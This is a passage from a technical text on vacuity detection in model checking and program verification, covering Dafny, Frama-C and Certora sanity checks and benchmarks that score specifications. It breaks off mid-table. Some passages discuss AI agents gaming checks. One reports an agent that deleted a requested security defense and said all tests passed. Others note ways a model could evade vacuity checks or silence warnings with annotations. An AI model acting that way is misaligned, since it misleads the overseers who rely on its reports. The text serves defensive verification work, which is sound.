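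Suppose ψ is positive and a replacement makes it true in more states. Then φ can only become true in more states, or stay as it was. The proof works outward from ψ, one operator at a time:

1. If a is true in more states, so are "a and b" and "a or b", or they are unchanged.
2. If a is true in more states, more states may have only successors that satisfy a, and none lose that property. This covers AX a, and similar arguments cover the other temporal operators.
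3. Negation reverses the direction, but a positive subformula has an even number of negations above it, so the reversals cancel.

The constant `false` holds in no state, so substituting it for a positive ψ makes φ hardest to satisfy. If φ[ψ ← false] holds in K, then φ[ψ ← x] holds for every x, and ψ doesn't affect φ. If φ holds but φ[ψ ← false] fails, then replacing ψ with `false` changes the result, so ψ does affect φ. The same argument works for a negative ψ, with `true` in place of `false`.

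In both cases the new formula implies φ, so if it also holds in the model, the system satisfies a stronger property than the engineer asked for. When φ fails, substituting the opposite constant for ψ shows whether φ would have failed regardless of ψ. Knowing this can save an engineer from studying a counterexample caused by a typing error.

### A three-state example

Take a system with the states idle, request and acknowledge:

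```
idle        -> idle, request
request     -> acknowledge
acknowledge -> idle
```

`req` is true only in the request state, and `ack` is true only in the acknowledge state. The formula AG(req ⇒ AX ack) requires an acknowledgement in the step right after every request, and it holds here.

We test `ack`, which occurs positively, by replacing it with `false`. Every state has a successor, so AX false is false everywhere, and AG(req ⇒ AX false) reduces to AG ¬req, "there is never a request". This fails because the request state is reachable. We test `req`, which occurs negatively, by replacing it with `true`. This gives AG AX ack, "every step leads to an acknowledgement", which fails because the system can stay idle. Both replacements make the formula fail, so the original formula holds non-vacuously.

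Two versions of the system each have one fault. The first is missing the arrow from idle to request. In the second, a wiring error keeps `ack` true in all three states.

| System | AG(req ⇒ AX ack) | AG ¬req | AG AX ack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Holds | Fails | Fails | Not vacuous |
| No requests | Holds | Holds | Fails | `ack` has no effect |
| `ack` always true | Holds | Fails | Holds | `req` has no effect |

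A plain model checker reports success for all three systems. The strengthened formulas distinguish them, but the engineer still has to work out why part of a formula has no effect. In the system without requests, for example, the check identifies `ack` as that part, but the fault lies with `req`.

The formula also contains the larger subformulas `AX ack` and `req ⇒ AX ack`, but a tool that only checks whether the formula is vacuous can skip them. If φ holds whatever replaces a larger subformula, it also holds when only one fact inside that subformula is replaced, so testing each basic fact is enough. A formula in which facts occur n times needs n additional checks, each taking about as long as the original. Since the time for one check grows in proportion to the length of the formula, the total time can grow with the square of the length. It still grows only linearly with the size of the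 model, which is usually the bottleneck.

### Interesting witnesses

A strengthened formula that fails is also useful, because the model checker produces a counterexample. For the working system, the counterexample to AG ¬req goes from idle to request. The original formula holds in that system, so the next state must contain the acknowledgement. The whole trace, idle–request–acknowledge, shows the formula being satisfied for the intended reason. Beer and colleagues called such a trace an *interesting witness*, and these traces revealed problems in about 10% of the non-vacuous formulas.

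An engineer who reads the trace might notice that the acknowledgement arrives while the circuit is still resetting, which the formula does not forbid. The witness helps because it gives the engineer a concrete example to inspect as well as a "passed" result. However, the engineer still has to spot the problem, and one trace shows only one way of satisfying the formula.

The IBM method produced witnesses for a restricted set of formulas about all paths. In *How Vacuous Is Vacuous?*, Gurfinkel and Chechik extended witnesses to every formula of CTL, the branching-time logic used in this section. A witness for a CTL formula sometimes needs more than one path. For example, if EF(a ∨ b) holds because one branch leads to a state with only a and another to a state with only b, their method returns both branches to show how each of a and b could matter.

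### Whether more checks find more problems

To make the check faster, Beer and colleagues replaced only one subformula in each formula. Their restricted logic let the user mark at most one side of each "and", "or" or implication as interesting, and the tool replaced the smallest interesting part. If the user marked the right side of AG(req ⇒ AX ack), the tool would test `ack` but not `req`, so it would miss the wiring error in the table above.

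*Vacuity Detection in Temporal Model Checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1999) removed both restrictions. Its method tests every occurrence of every subformula and works for CTL*, a logic that includes both CTL and LTL, which describes executions one at a time. The paper left open whether the additional work was practical and whether engineers would care about the results.

Purandare and Somenzi tested both questions in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002). They built a thorough check into the model checker VIS and ran it on 588 formulas for 88 models, which ranged from textbook puzzles to parts of processors. Of the 588 formulas, 470 passed. The tool generated 2,880 strengthened versions and found that 547 (19%) also held. Those 547 came from 100 formulas in 35 models, so about a fifth of the formulas that passed did so vacuously.

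The older IBM method could check only 411 of the 588 formulas, and it found 34 vacuous ones in 8 models. The thorough check flagged about three times as many, partly because it could handle the other 177 formulas and partly because it tested more of each formula. The match with IBM's 20% is probably a coincidence, since IBM's figure came from first runs on new designs, using a less sensitive method that flagged only 6% of the formulas here.

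The number of strengthened versions that hold is also a poor measure of the number of mistakes, because one fault can make many of them hold at once. A single model, `fru32`, accounted for 128 of the 547.

A floating-point multiplier shows what the additional checks can find. Several of its formulas had the form AG(p ⇒ AX AX AX q), because the circuit takes three clock cycles to finish an operation. The IBM method replaces q with `false`, which reduces the formula to AG ¬p. Since p did occur in the first cycle, that version failed and the method reported no problem. The thorough check went further into another formula for the same circuit, which required a valid output whenever an operation started with two valid inputs. It tried 24 replacements, and 20 of the resulting formulas held. When Purandare and Somenzi examined them, they found that:

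- the model of the environment never assigned a value to the input that starts an operation;
- an overflow could make the top bit of the result's exponent wrong;
- the output was always valid, whatever the inputs were, so the engineer could drop the formula's premise.

Checking a formula together with all its strengthened versions usually took about as long as checking the formula alone. The tool works through the formula from the inside out and reuses results across versions. When it replaces `req` in AG(req ⇒ AX ack), for example, it can reuse what it has already computed for AX ack. The states that satisfy a strengthened version also satisfy the original, so the tool can use them as a starting point when it checks the original. If the strengthened version holds in the initial states, the tool can skip the original, so the combined check was occasionally faster than plain model checking.

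Even a thorough vacuity check examines only the properties someone has written. If the three-state example gains an arrow from idle to acknowledge, the system can send an acknowledgment without a request. AG(req ⇒ AX ack) still holds and both strengthened versions still fail, so the check gives no warning. *Coverage* measurement, which Purandare and Somenzi describe as the other main way to assess a set of properties, looks for this kind of gap by altering the model and keeping the formulas. If the model with the new arrow still passes every formula, none of them rules out an unrequested acknowledgment.

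### Facts that occur several times

The polarity argument needs all the replaced occurrences to have the same polarity. Consider

AG(AX p ∨ AX ¬p)

which requires the next value of p to be determined in every state. Either all successors satisfy p or none of them do. The two occurrences of p have opposite polarities. Replace both with `true`, and AX p becomes AX true, which always holds. Replace both with `false`, and AX ¬p always holds. A check that tried only these constants would report that p has no effect in any system, although the formula plainly says something about p.

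*Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (Armoni, Fix and colleagues, 2003) seeks a definition that handles such cases and whose result doesn't change when someone makes an irrelevant change to the model. A system with a single state that loops back to itself illustrates the problem. It has only one possible next state, so the next value of any fact is determined, and every replacement for p leaves the formula true. The formula is therefore vacuous in p under the earlier definition, applied to both occurrences of p at once.

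Connecting an unrelated component with a signal q that can change freely makes the vacuity warning disappear. The behavior of p is the same as before, but q is now available as a replacement, and AG(AX q ∨ AX ¬q) fails. Gurfinkel and Chechik give a similar example in which the warning disappears when the logic gains an operator for "in the previous state", even though neither the formula nor the system has changed.

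Replacing p with arbitrary sets of states, instead of formulas, removes the dependence on q but makes the result depend on how the model is drawn. Suppose the engineer draws the one-state system as two identical states, each leading to both. The two models satisfy the same temporal formulas. But in the new model, a replacement that holds in only one of the states leaves the next value undetermined, so the formula is no longer vacuous, as it was in the original.

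For LTL, Armoni and colleagues solved this by letting the replacement be true or false independently at each moment of each execution. Gurfinkel and Chechik showed that this solution fails for branching-time logic and proposed *bisimulation vacuity* instead. A formula that passes is vacuous in ψ only if it still passes under every replacement of ψ in every model with the same behavior as the given one. By this definition, p matters in both drawings.

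Detecting bisimulation vacuity, the general definition, is EXPTIME-complete for CTL, so the worst cases take exponential time, whereas ordinary CTL model checking takes polynomial time. However, ordinary model checking can detect a vacuous pass for formulas that quantify only over all paths, and when a subformula occurs only once, all of these definitions agree with the original one. Most everyday requirements of the form "whenever this happens, that follows" belong to one of these easier groups.

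### Several parts at once

Testing parts separately can hide an important difference. Suppose a system must answer every request by granting or rejecting it:

AG(req ⇒ (grant ∨ reject))

If a tool reports that `grant` has no effect and that `reject` has no effect, the system could have no requests, or it could both grant and reject every request, so that either answer alone satisfies the formula.

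Gurfinkel and Chechik distinguish such cases by checking for *mutual vacuity*, which means replacing several parts of the formula at once. Replacing both answers with `false` gives AG ¬req. If AG ¬req holds, the original formula is mutually vacuous in `grant` and `reject`, and the engineer should find out why no requests arrive. If it fails, requests arrive and receive contradictory answers, which is probably a bug in the design.

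Their method reports the largest sets of facts that are irrelevant together. It needs up to 3ⁿ checks for n facts, because each fact may keep its place or give way to `true` or `false`. Ten facts already allow 59,049 combinations. Gurfinkel and Chechik recast the whole search as a single model-checking problem with more than two truth values. The simplest version, for one fact, adds a value M, for "matters". It follows these rules:

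| Expression | Value |
|---|---|
| true ∧ M | M |
| false ∧ M | false |
| true ∨ M | true |
| false ∨ M | M |
| ¬M | M |

Replacing `ack` with M in AG(req ⇒ AX ack) gives AG(req ⇒ AX M). In the system without requests, `req` is false in the only reachable state, so the implication is true whatever M stands for, and the formula evaluates to true. In the working system, the request state gives true ⇒ M, so the formula evaluates to M. One evaluation is therefore enough to determine whether `ack` affects the result. Tracking several facts together requires many more truth values, and the complexity remains exponential in the worst case. Gurfinkel and Chechik conjectured that a direct implementation would be practical, but did not test one.

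### Specifications without a system

All these checks need a model of the system, but designers sometimes write the properties first and build the hardware to match. For that situation, Fisman and colleagues defined *inherent vacuity*. A specification is inherently vacuous if some part can be replaced to give a simpler specification with the same meaning. For example, a designer might write

AG(req ⇒ AF ack) ∧ AG AF ack

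The right-hand clause requires acknowledgements to keep coming whether or not there are requests, so it implies the left-hand clause. Replacing `req` with `true` makes the two clauses identical without changing the formula's meaning, so `req` cannot affect whether any system satisfies the formula.

The connection with ordinary vacuity follows from the polarity argument. A strengthened formula always implies the original, so if every system that satisfies the original also satisfies the strengthened version, the two are equivalent. The Bosch requirement about the accelerator pedal was vacuous in this sense, and a program contract can be vacuous in the same way even before its method has a body.

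The test can't detect the original antecedent failure, because AG(req ⇒ AF ack) has no redundant part on its own. It becomes vacuous only in a system that makes no requests.

### Warnings that users ignore

Vacuity depends on a formula's syntax as well as its meaning. Purandare and Somenzi found an example in a model of the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle in which neighbors at a round table share chopsticks. The formula requires that a philosopher and the neighbor on the right never both hold the chopstick between them. It describes each philosopher's state with the values "left", "right" and "both", but the model stores these states as two bits, one per chopstick. The check reported that the formula could be shortened to mention only the relevant bits. The shorter formula is equivalent, so the warning did not reveal a real problem. Purandare and Somenzi considered such reports acceptable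 given the bugs that the check found elsewhere, but they supported this with case studies and did not count how many of the 100 vacuous formulas had real problems.

Simple formulas can trigger a vacuity warning every time they pass. Suppose a specification requires p ∨ q in the initial state. If either p or q holds there, the other has no effect on the result. The formula is therefore vacuous in every system that satisfies it and has one initial state, yet a designer may have good reason to permit either.

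Other warnings are true and useful without revealing a bug. Another circuit in Purandare and Somenzi's experiments keeps track of the smallest and largest numbers in a stream. On reset, it sets the minimum to the highest possible value and the maximum to 0. One formula identified the reset state by all the bits of both numbers, and the check showed that the top bit of each was enough. The top bits are enough because, after any input, the minimum is no greater than the maximum, so the minimum can't start with 1 while the maximum starts with 0. The engineers learned a new fact about the circuit and could strengthen the formula.

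This seems hard to reconcile with IBM's experience that vacuous passes always pointed to real problems, probably because the IBM method tested only one carefully chosen part of each formula, while later methods tested every part. Shoham Ben-David, who worked on the IBM study, later criticized the broader definitions in *Vacuity in practice*, written with Copty and colleagues. They observed that some definitions need algorithms that take a lot of computation, and that engineers do not regard all the vacuity found in real projects as a problem, so a user might wait a long time for results of no interest. They proposed concentrating on *temporal antecedent failure*, a narrower notion closer to the one Beatty and Bryant started with.

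In *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* (2013), Ben-David and Kupferman kept the broader definition and ranked the warnings. They considered a random execution in which each fact is equally likely to be true or false at every step. The less likely the strengthened formula is to hold in such an execution, the more suspicious they considered a system that satisfies it.

The two strengthened versions of AG(req ⇒ AF ack) have probabilities at opposite extremes. AG ¬req holds only if every toss for `req` comes up false. The chance of that is about one in a million after 20 steps and tends to 0, so a system that satisfies this version deserves attention. AG AF ack requires acknowledgements to keep recurring, which happens with probability 1 in an endless series of tosses. Healthy systems can satisfy it too. For example, if the three-state system could not stay idle, it would cycle through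 request and acknowledge forever, and `req` would have no effect on whether the formula holds, even though every request was answered.

The probability alone doesn't help with every formula. AG(req ⇒ AX ack) has a one-in-four chance of failing at each step of a random execution, since `req` must be true and `ack` false in the next step. Over an endless execution it is certain to fail, so its probability is 0. Each strengthened version implies the original and therefore also has probability 0, so the system with no requests and the system with `ack` always true get the same rank. This tie does no harm because both systems are faulty. But the shortened formula for the dining philosophers also has probability 0, so a harmless difference in notation would rank near the top of the list.

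## Vacuity checks for preconditions, postconditions and code

The model checkers' method also works on program contracts. The check replaces one part of a verified triple {P} C {Q} so that the proof becomes harder, then runs the verifier again. If verification still succeeds, the original part had no effect on the result. In the obligation P ⇒ wp(C, Q), Q has positive polarity and P has negative polarity, so `false` replaces Q, and `true` replaces P or one of its clauses. The program C has no polarity because it isn't a formula. Its hardest replacement is a statement that gives the output an arbitrary value, because Q must then hold for every possible output.

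### What a surviving proof means

With `false` as the postcondition, the obligation becomes P ⇒ wp(C, false). Ordinary code that finishes must end in some state, and no state satisfies `false`. So wp(C, false) is never true, and the obligation holds only if P is never true either.

That argument has two gaps. An endless loop satisfies even the postcondition `false` if the verifier doesn't require termination. The verifier may also rely on assumptions besides P, such as axioms, and `false` follows if those contradict P or each other. So a proof of {P} C {false} means that P is unsatisfiable, the assumptions conflict, or C never returns, and someone has to find out which.

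A contradiction may affect only part of the code. Suppose that, only for sequences of more than 100 elements, `Max` called a method with an impossible postcondition. `Max` would still return normally for other sequences, so the verifier would fail to prove `ensures false` and the contradiction would stay hidden. To catch such cases, some tools try to prove `false` at several points inside the body, a technique called smoke testing.

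To replace the code in Dafny, one can write `r := *`, which assigns an arbitrary value to r. The obligation is then

for every x and r, P(x) ⇒ Q(x, r)

If the postcondition Q verifies for an arbitrary result r, the precondition P already implies Q, and Q does not constrain the program. This check catches `ensures true`, `exists` clauses mistakenly written with `==>`, and postconditions that only repeat the precondition. It finds more when applied to one clause at a time. In a contract that requires `|s| > 0`, the clause `|s| == 0 ==> r == 0` verifies for an arbitrary r, even if the rest of the postcondition is sound. An unsatisfiable P also makes the check succeed, so it is best to try `false` as the postcondition first.

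Finally, one can drop a clause of P. If the proof still succeeds, it did not depend on that clause. An unneeded clause can be harmless, for instance when the author wants to allow a faster implementation later that relies on it.

The table applies the three replacements to contracts from earlier sections. "Alarm" means that the altered version still verifies.

| Contract and body | Postcondition `false` | Arbitrary output | Precondition clause dropped |
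|---|---|---|---|
| `Max`, full contract | – | – | – |
| `InsertFirst`, contradictory precondition | Alarm | Alarm | – |
| `Max`, postcondition repeats the precondition | – | Alarm | – |
| `Max`, one-element sequences only | – | – | – |

The contract in the last row is nearly useless, but the checks don't flag it. Its precondition is satisfiable, its postcondition excludes wrong answers, and the body `r := s[0]` could read out of bounds without the precondition.

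### Two ways to write "result >= 0"

Tan's Cowbell Packing program, `result := 0` with the postcondition `result >= 0`, is just as hard to catch. Replacing the postcondition with `ensures false` makes the proof fail because the method returns normally. Making the output arbitrary also makes it fail, because the result could be −1. Neither change produces a warning, and neither should, because the contract isn't vacuous. It excludes negative results, and the assignment guarantees that the result isn't negative. A vacuity check tests whether each part affects the proof, so a weak postcondition can pass.

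If a proof still succeeds without one of its preconditions, the postcondition may be too weak or missing. For example, if a contract like this one also required a nonempty sequence, the proof would succeed without that clause, because the body never looks at the sequence. Dafny's documentation has a similar example, a binary search whose precondition says that the array is sorted. The method has no postcondition, so Dafny proves little more than that the search stays inside the array, which doesn't depend on the order of the elements. Dafny reports the precondition as unnecessary, but the better repair is probably to keep it and add the postcondition that −1 means the key is absent. Proving that postcondition would require a sorted array.

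Now write the Cowbell postcondition differently:

```
ensures result > 0 || result == 0
```

For integers, `result > 0 || result == 0` means the same as `result >= 0`. Replacing the left side with `false` leaves `result == 0`. The body `result := 0` still verifies, so this time the check reports that `result > 0` had no effect. A correct program, which returns 0 for some inputs and a positive number for others, would fail verification if either side were replaced. The rewritten contract therefore lets the check distinguish the two programs, although both versions permit the same outputs.

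The difference matters in practice because many contracts already contain an "or". In the contract for `Find`, the half about a real position can be replaced with `false`, and the degenerate body `r := -1` still verifies. The check therefore catches a method that never searches.

Exploiting this by splitting every `>=` into two cases would also flag correct programs, such as one that returns the length of a nonempty sequence and therefore never returns 0. A model could also easily evade the check by returning 0 for short sequences and 1 for long ones, or by avoiding "or" if it writes its own contract.

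Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* describes a version of this check that needs no prover. It treats the specification as a small program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. It calls a pass vacuous if the tests never execute some branch of that program. For `Find` with the body `r := -1`, the branch that checks whether x occurs at position r would never run. An unexecuted branch can also mean that the test suite is too small, so the engineer should try more inputs before blaming the code. The method again finds nothing for `result >= 0`, because it is a single comparison with no branches.

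### What existing verifiers check

Besides Dafny, several verifiers offer these checks. Frama-C's manual, Debian's *boogie(1)* manual page for Boogie, and AdaCore's *How to Use GNATprove in a Team* describe the options. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes the checks in a verifier for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. All of these checks are off by default.

| Tool | Option | Replacement |
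|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` | Each statement to prove becomes `false` |
| Dafny | `--warn-redundant-assumptions` | Each assumption becomes `true` |
| Boogie | `/smoke` | Adds `assert false` at some points in the code |
| Frama-C | `-wp-smoke-tests` | Tries to prove `false` from preconditions and loop invariants, and at points in the code |
| GNATprove | `--proof-warnings=on` | Looks for preconditions, postconditions and assumptions that are always false, and for unreachable branches |
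| Certora | `--rule_sanity basic` | Ignores the assertions and asks whether any execution reaches the end |
| Certora | `--rule_sanity advanced` | Also removes preconditions and simplifies each "or" and implication |

Dafny gets its answers from the original proof instead of running a new one for each replacement. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes how Dafny gives each assertion and assumption its own Boolean variable v. An assertion of p becomes v ∧ p, and an assumption of p becomes v ⇒ p. When every variable is true, the formula is the ordinary proof obligation. Setting a variable to false makes its assertion false or its assumption trivially true, which are the same replacements that polarity requires.

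When the solver finds a proof, it can also return a list of switches that were sufficient for it, called an *unsatisfiable core*. If an assertion's switch is missing from the list, the proof would have succeeded with `false` in its place. Assignments have switches too, because Boogie treats `result := 0` as an assumption about the new value of `result`. Turning that assumption off leaves the value arbitrary. Dafny can therefore log the statements that no proof used. In the binary search without a postcondition, these include both `return` statements. In the Cowbell program, the proof uses the assignment, so the whole body counts as covered.

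The solver doesn't guarantee the shortest possible list, so Dafny can miss a part that the proof didn't need. The switches also make some proofs harder. Tomb and Joshi tested four code bases with about 22,800 proof goals in total. Total time rose by 20% to 73%, depending on the project, although the median query took about as long as before. Failed proofs rose from 6 to 28.

The same run produced 707 warnings. About three quarters concerned assumptions or intermediate assertions that the proofs didn't need. Another 69 came from a contradiction in Dafny's background axioms, which the developers then fixed. Tomb and Joshi considered this contradiction the most significant specification mistake they found. Their breakdown of the warnings lists no contradictory preconditions. AdaCore gives two reasons to turn on GNATprove's warnings, one of which is that they can reveal an inconsistency inside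 the tool that could make it accept anything. The GNATprove check takes about one second per property.

Boogie's smoke test was less usable than Dafny's method. On the one project where Tomb and Joshi could compare them, the smoke test took longer and produced 2,897 warnings, while Dafny's method produced 78. The smoke test's warnings also referred to the generated Boogie code rather than the Dafny program.

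Frama-C limits the number of tests by choosing where to place them, using rules described in *No Smoke without Fire* (Blanchard, Correnson and colleagues, 2024). It puts a test at the start of every function, loop and branch, and after every call. A run of plain assignments needs only one test, because an execution that reaches the first assignment reaches them all. The tool tries to prove `false` at each point but doesn't let later proofs assume it, because assuming `false` would make everything after that point provable.

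The tests after calls catch contradictions in the contracts of functions that have no code yet. In one example, the contract for `incr` says that it adds one to a variable and also that it changes nothing in memory. Frama-C accepted the claim that a `main` function returns 42 after calling `incr` once on a variable equal to 0. With smoke tests on, it flagged both the call and the code after it.

Certora's documentation shows how a contradiction can come from the code even when the preconditions are sensible. In its example, a rule asserts that the recipient has a positive balance after a deposit and then a transfer, using the same transaction settings for both calls. Because `deposit` fails unless the transaction carries money and `transfer` fails if it does, no execution reaches the assertion, and the rule passes without checking anything. Certora's *CLI Options* recommends using the sanity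 checks routinely, and especially when a rule passes "surprisingly quickly or easily".

The advanced mode would flag the degenerate `Find`, because it reports an "or" when one side is always true. It also reports any assertion that the code satisfies even without the preconditions. It would therefore flag `result := 0` with the assertion `result >= 0`, but also a correct absolute-value function with the same assertion. Certora suggests starting with the basic mode because the advanced one flags some correct rules.

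### Timeouts and deliberately dead code

A model checker can, in principle, always decide whether a strengthened formula holds in a finite model, but the solver behind a program verifier may stop without an answer. Ordinary verification treats this as a failure and shows the user an error, while a smoke test treats it as a success because the user hopes that `false` is not provable. Frama-C reports "Passed" when its provers return no answer or run out of time, and its manual warns that this result can never prove the annotations consistent. The default limit is 2 seconds per test, compared with 10 seconds for Boogie, according to Debian.

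Certora's *Prover Release Notes* (2024) list a fix in version 7.3.0 that stops the Certora Prover from showing a rule as verified if the rule's sanity check timed out.

Blanchard and colleagues measured the effect of the time limit on a JavaCard virtual machine, the software that runs applets on smart cards. The project had over 7,000 lines of C and more than 30,000 lines of specification. Frama-C generated 2,350 smoke tests, of which 37 revealed unreachable code. When the researchers cut the limit to 1 second, the solver missed five of the 37. With a 10-second limit, it found no additional unreachable code. The tests added about 20 minutes to a proof run of over four hours.

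An example input shows that a precondition is satisfiable more reliably than a failed attempt to prove it contradictory. The input [7] satisfies |s| > 0, so that precondition is satisfiable, whatever the solver can prove. This check could take almost no extra work for a benchmark or training task that comes with test inputs.

All 37 alarms in the JavaCard project were harmless, because the developers had good reasons for the unreachable code. Such code is often defensive. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a division function that requires b > 0 but still returns 0 if b is 0. A proof by contradiction also reaches `false` on purpose. Tomb and Joshi found 31 warnings of that kind.

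Programmers can silence these alarms. Frama-C accepts an `assert \false` annotation at a point the programmer believes is unreachable, but it still has to prove the annotation. In Dafny, `{:contradiction}` marks an assertion as part of an intentional proof by contradiction. Dafny's *Releases* note that builds with warnings now need `--allow-warnings` to pass, so an agent that has to deliver a passing build has a reason to add either annotation. Neither lets the agent prove anything new, but both can hide a contradictory contract, so an integrity audit should list every place they appear.

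### Proving that a task is impossible

A coding agent often receives two specifications, a description in words and a set of tests. If they contradict each other, no program can satisfy both. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) presents a tool that looks for such conflicts before the agent starts. Its example is a security fix in which someone had altered a test. The task explicitly asked the agent to keep a defense against session fixation, an attack that takes over a user's login session. The agent deleted the defense and reported that all tests passed.

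SpecGuard tries to prove in Lean that

there is no program f such that Spec(f) and Test(f)

where Spec is a formal version of the description and Test a formal version of the tests. Language models write both, in three steps:

1. An agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behavior as a Lean function.
2. Another agent translates the tests into Lean without judging whether they are right.
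3. The last agent writes a connector, which runs the Lean function on each test's input and compares the output with the expected one.

Lean then evaluates the comparisons. In one task, the web framework Django had to print years with four digits, but the altered test expected "001" for the year 1. The Lean function returned "0001", so the comparison failed. Any program that agrees with the function on every input must also fail the test, so the claim about all programs follows. The translation is the difficult step, since the proof is a short calculation. The approach could wrongly report a conflict when a description allows several outputs, because the function returns only one of them and the test may expect another.

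Biyani and Dvijotham took 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, and altered the tests to contradict the descriptions. "Detected" in the table includes conflicts that SpecGuard certified in Lean and those it found only by running the Lean function. The false positives come from the same tasks with their original tests.

| Model | Detected | Certified | Wrongly cleared | Inconclusive | False positives |
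|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |

Different models achieved the highest detection rate (72.8%) and the highest certification rate (51.1%). Some inconclusive results are correct because 51 of the altered tests concern behavior that isn't in the description.

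A certificate proves a conflict between the two translations, which may not match the originals. In a manual audit of 60 certificates, 15 from each model, 52 were faithful, two weak and six spurious. All 30 from the two Claude models were faithful. In one of the audited certificates, the altered test expected an error when the program saved a figure. The Lean function's output type could not represent an error, so the connector always reported a mismatch without reading what the test expected. The conflict was real and the proof valid, but the certificate was vacuous because the proof would have been the same for any expected result. Replacing the expected result with an arbitrary value would have revealed this.

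GPT-5.6 Sol detected 60.2% of the conflicts with 2.3% false positives when it simply read each task and voted five times. Both figures are slightly better than SpecGuard's with the same model. But the voting method declared the other 39.8% of conflicted tasks free of conflict, while SpecGuard cleared only 8.1% and marked the others it didn't detect as inconclusive. A SpecGuard user who held back inconclusive tasks as well as reported conflicts would stop about 92% of the conflicted tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones. On 22 real conflicts from GitHub, SpecGuard reported nine, eight with certificates. It cleared one and was inconclusive on twelve.

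Impossible tasks and weak specifications are opposite problems. Each requirement rules out some programs, so a task is impossible when no programs are left and a specification is weak when too many are left. Adding a test can therefore create a conflict but can't weaken the specification, while deleting every test removes all conflicts but lets any wrong program pass. Cowbell Packing has no conflict, since a program that computes the right number satisfies both the description and `result >= 0`. SpecGuard would be right to clear it, even though `result := 0` would still verify.

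## Testing whether a specification rejects wrong outputs

Cowbell Packing's contract, `result >= 0`, passes a vacuity check because it excludes some outputs, but one test shows that it excludes too few. If we add 1 to the right answer for any input, the postcondition is still true, so the contract permits a wrong answer.

Judging a contract this way means checking that it accepts every correct input–output pair and rejects the wrong ones. Verifying a program already known to be correct largely establishes the first property, because it shows that the contract accepts that program's output on every allowed input. It doesn't show that the contract rejects wrong outputs, since a correct program also verifies against `ensures true`.

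### Acceptance and rejection scores

A *positive test* pairs an input with a correct output, and a negative test pairs an allowed input with a wrong one. For a contract with precondition P and postcondition Q:

- The *acceptance score* is the share of positive tests (x, y) for which P(x) and Q(x, y) are both true.
- The *rejection score* is the share of negative tests (x, y) for which Q(x, y) is false.

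Here are one positive and three negative tests for the maximum:

| Test | r is at least every element | r occurs in s | Both clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 7] → 7 (correct) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| [3, 7] → 3 (wrong) | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 7] → 0 (wrong) | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3, 7] → 8 (wrong) | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Rejection score | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

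The output 8 is the only wrong answer that the clause "at least every element" accepts. Without that test, the clause would score 100%, because the other wrong answers are too small to satisfy it.

Random tests would also find this defect quickly. In the earlier example with 27 pairs, the clause accepts 5 of the 18 wrong ones, so ten wrong pairs drawn at random would expose it 96% of the time. Random tests work much less well on a contract like `changeCase`'s, which accepts only 25 of the 65,535 wrong answers for a lowercase letter. A thousand random wrong answers would miss the problem about two times in three, whereas someone who thinks to try 'B' as the answer for 'a' needs only one test.

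Papers usually call the two properties soundness and completeness, but they disagree about which is which. *VERINA* and *Verus-SpecGym* call a postcondition sound if it rejects wrong outputs. Such a postcondition is complete in the VeriContest benchmark, described next, and in the work of Huang and colleagues, who used the rejection score as a training reward.

### Running the postcondition as code

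Lahiri's *Evaluating LLM-driven user-intent formalization for verification-aware languages* (2024) brought test-based scoring to verification languages, scoring Dafny contracts without a reference contract. *Verus-SpecGym* groups it with methods that test whether a contract rejects faulty variants. Newer benchmarks use the same idea with much larger test suites. They also score preconditions and postconditions separately and often run the clauses as ordinary code.

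*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,006 programming-contest problems, each with a Verus contract, a Rust program that the contest site accepts, and a proof. Its tool Post2Exe translates a postcondition into an executable Rust program. For instance, a clause saying that no element equals the target can become a loop that returns false at the first match. Running the translated postcondition on a test returns true or false.

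For the positive tests, a language model writes a program that generates inputs, and Verus must prove that every generated input satisfies the precondition. The reference program supplies the outputs. The wrong outputs come from three sources:

1. A language model writes five subtly broken versions of the reference program. The pipeline keeps those that pass some of the positive tests but not all.
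2. An automatic tool makes small edits to the reference program, such as swapping an operator or replacing a return value.
3. Another step alters correct outputs directly, for example by adding 1, substituting zero or reversing a list.

Each problem has an average of 246 positive and 2,255 negative tests. Negative tests made by altering the right answer matter for a task like finding the maximum, where adding 1 to the right answer gives a wrong output that the specification "at least every element" still accepts.

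Post2Exe translated 854 of the 1,006 postconditions, and the negative tests showed that 60 of the 854 (7%) were too weak, even though human experts had already reviewed the contracts and corrected 45. One of the 60 was for a problem whose correct output is the first and last positions of a value in a sorted array, or −1 for both if the value is absent. The contract didn't require each position to be −1 or nonnegative, so it accepted [−9, −8].

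Reviewers checked the other 152 postconditions by hand and found 13 more that were too weak. One was for a problem about dividing tomato and cheese slices between two kinds of burger. It required that a solution exist if the program returned two numbers, but didn't require the program to return two numbers if a solution existed. A program could therefore satisfy it by always returning an empty list, much as the degenerate `Find` always returns −1. The two reviewers initially disagreed about 21 of the 152 postconditions, including this one.

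### Wrong answers from real programs

*Verus-SpecGym* takes its negative tests from "hacks" on the contest site Codeforces. A hack is an input that a participant submits to break someone else's solution, even after that solution has passed the official tests. If the site rules the input invalid, it becomes a test that a good precondition should reject. If the input is valid, the attacked program runs on it and the site's checker judges the output, which becomes a positive test for the postcondition if it is correct and a negative test if it is wrong.

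The checker can accept several answers to the same input, so a contract doesn't score lower for deliberately allowing more than one. A method that counts any output that differs from the reference as wrong works only for problems with a single right answer.

The benchmark has 581 problems, with an average of 55 negative tests for the postcondition and 21 invalid inputs for the precondition. Agents could run Verus and had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. They saw three sample tests, all of which a correct contract should accept. The table shows the share of problems on which each model's contract passed every test, first using only the tests that a contract should accept and then using all of them:

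| Model | Should-accept tests only | All tests |
|---|---|---|
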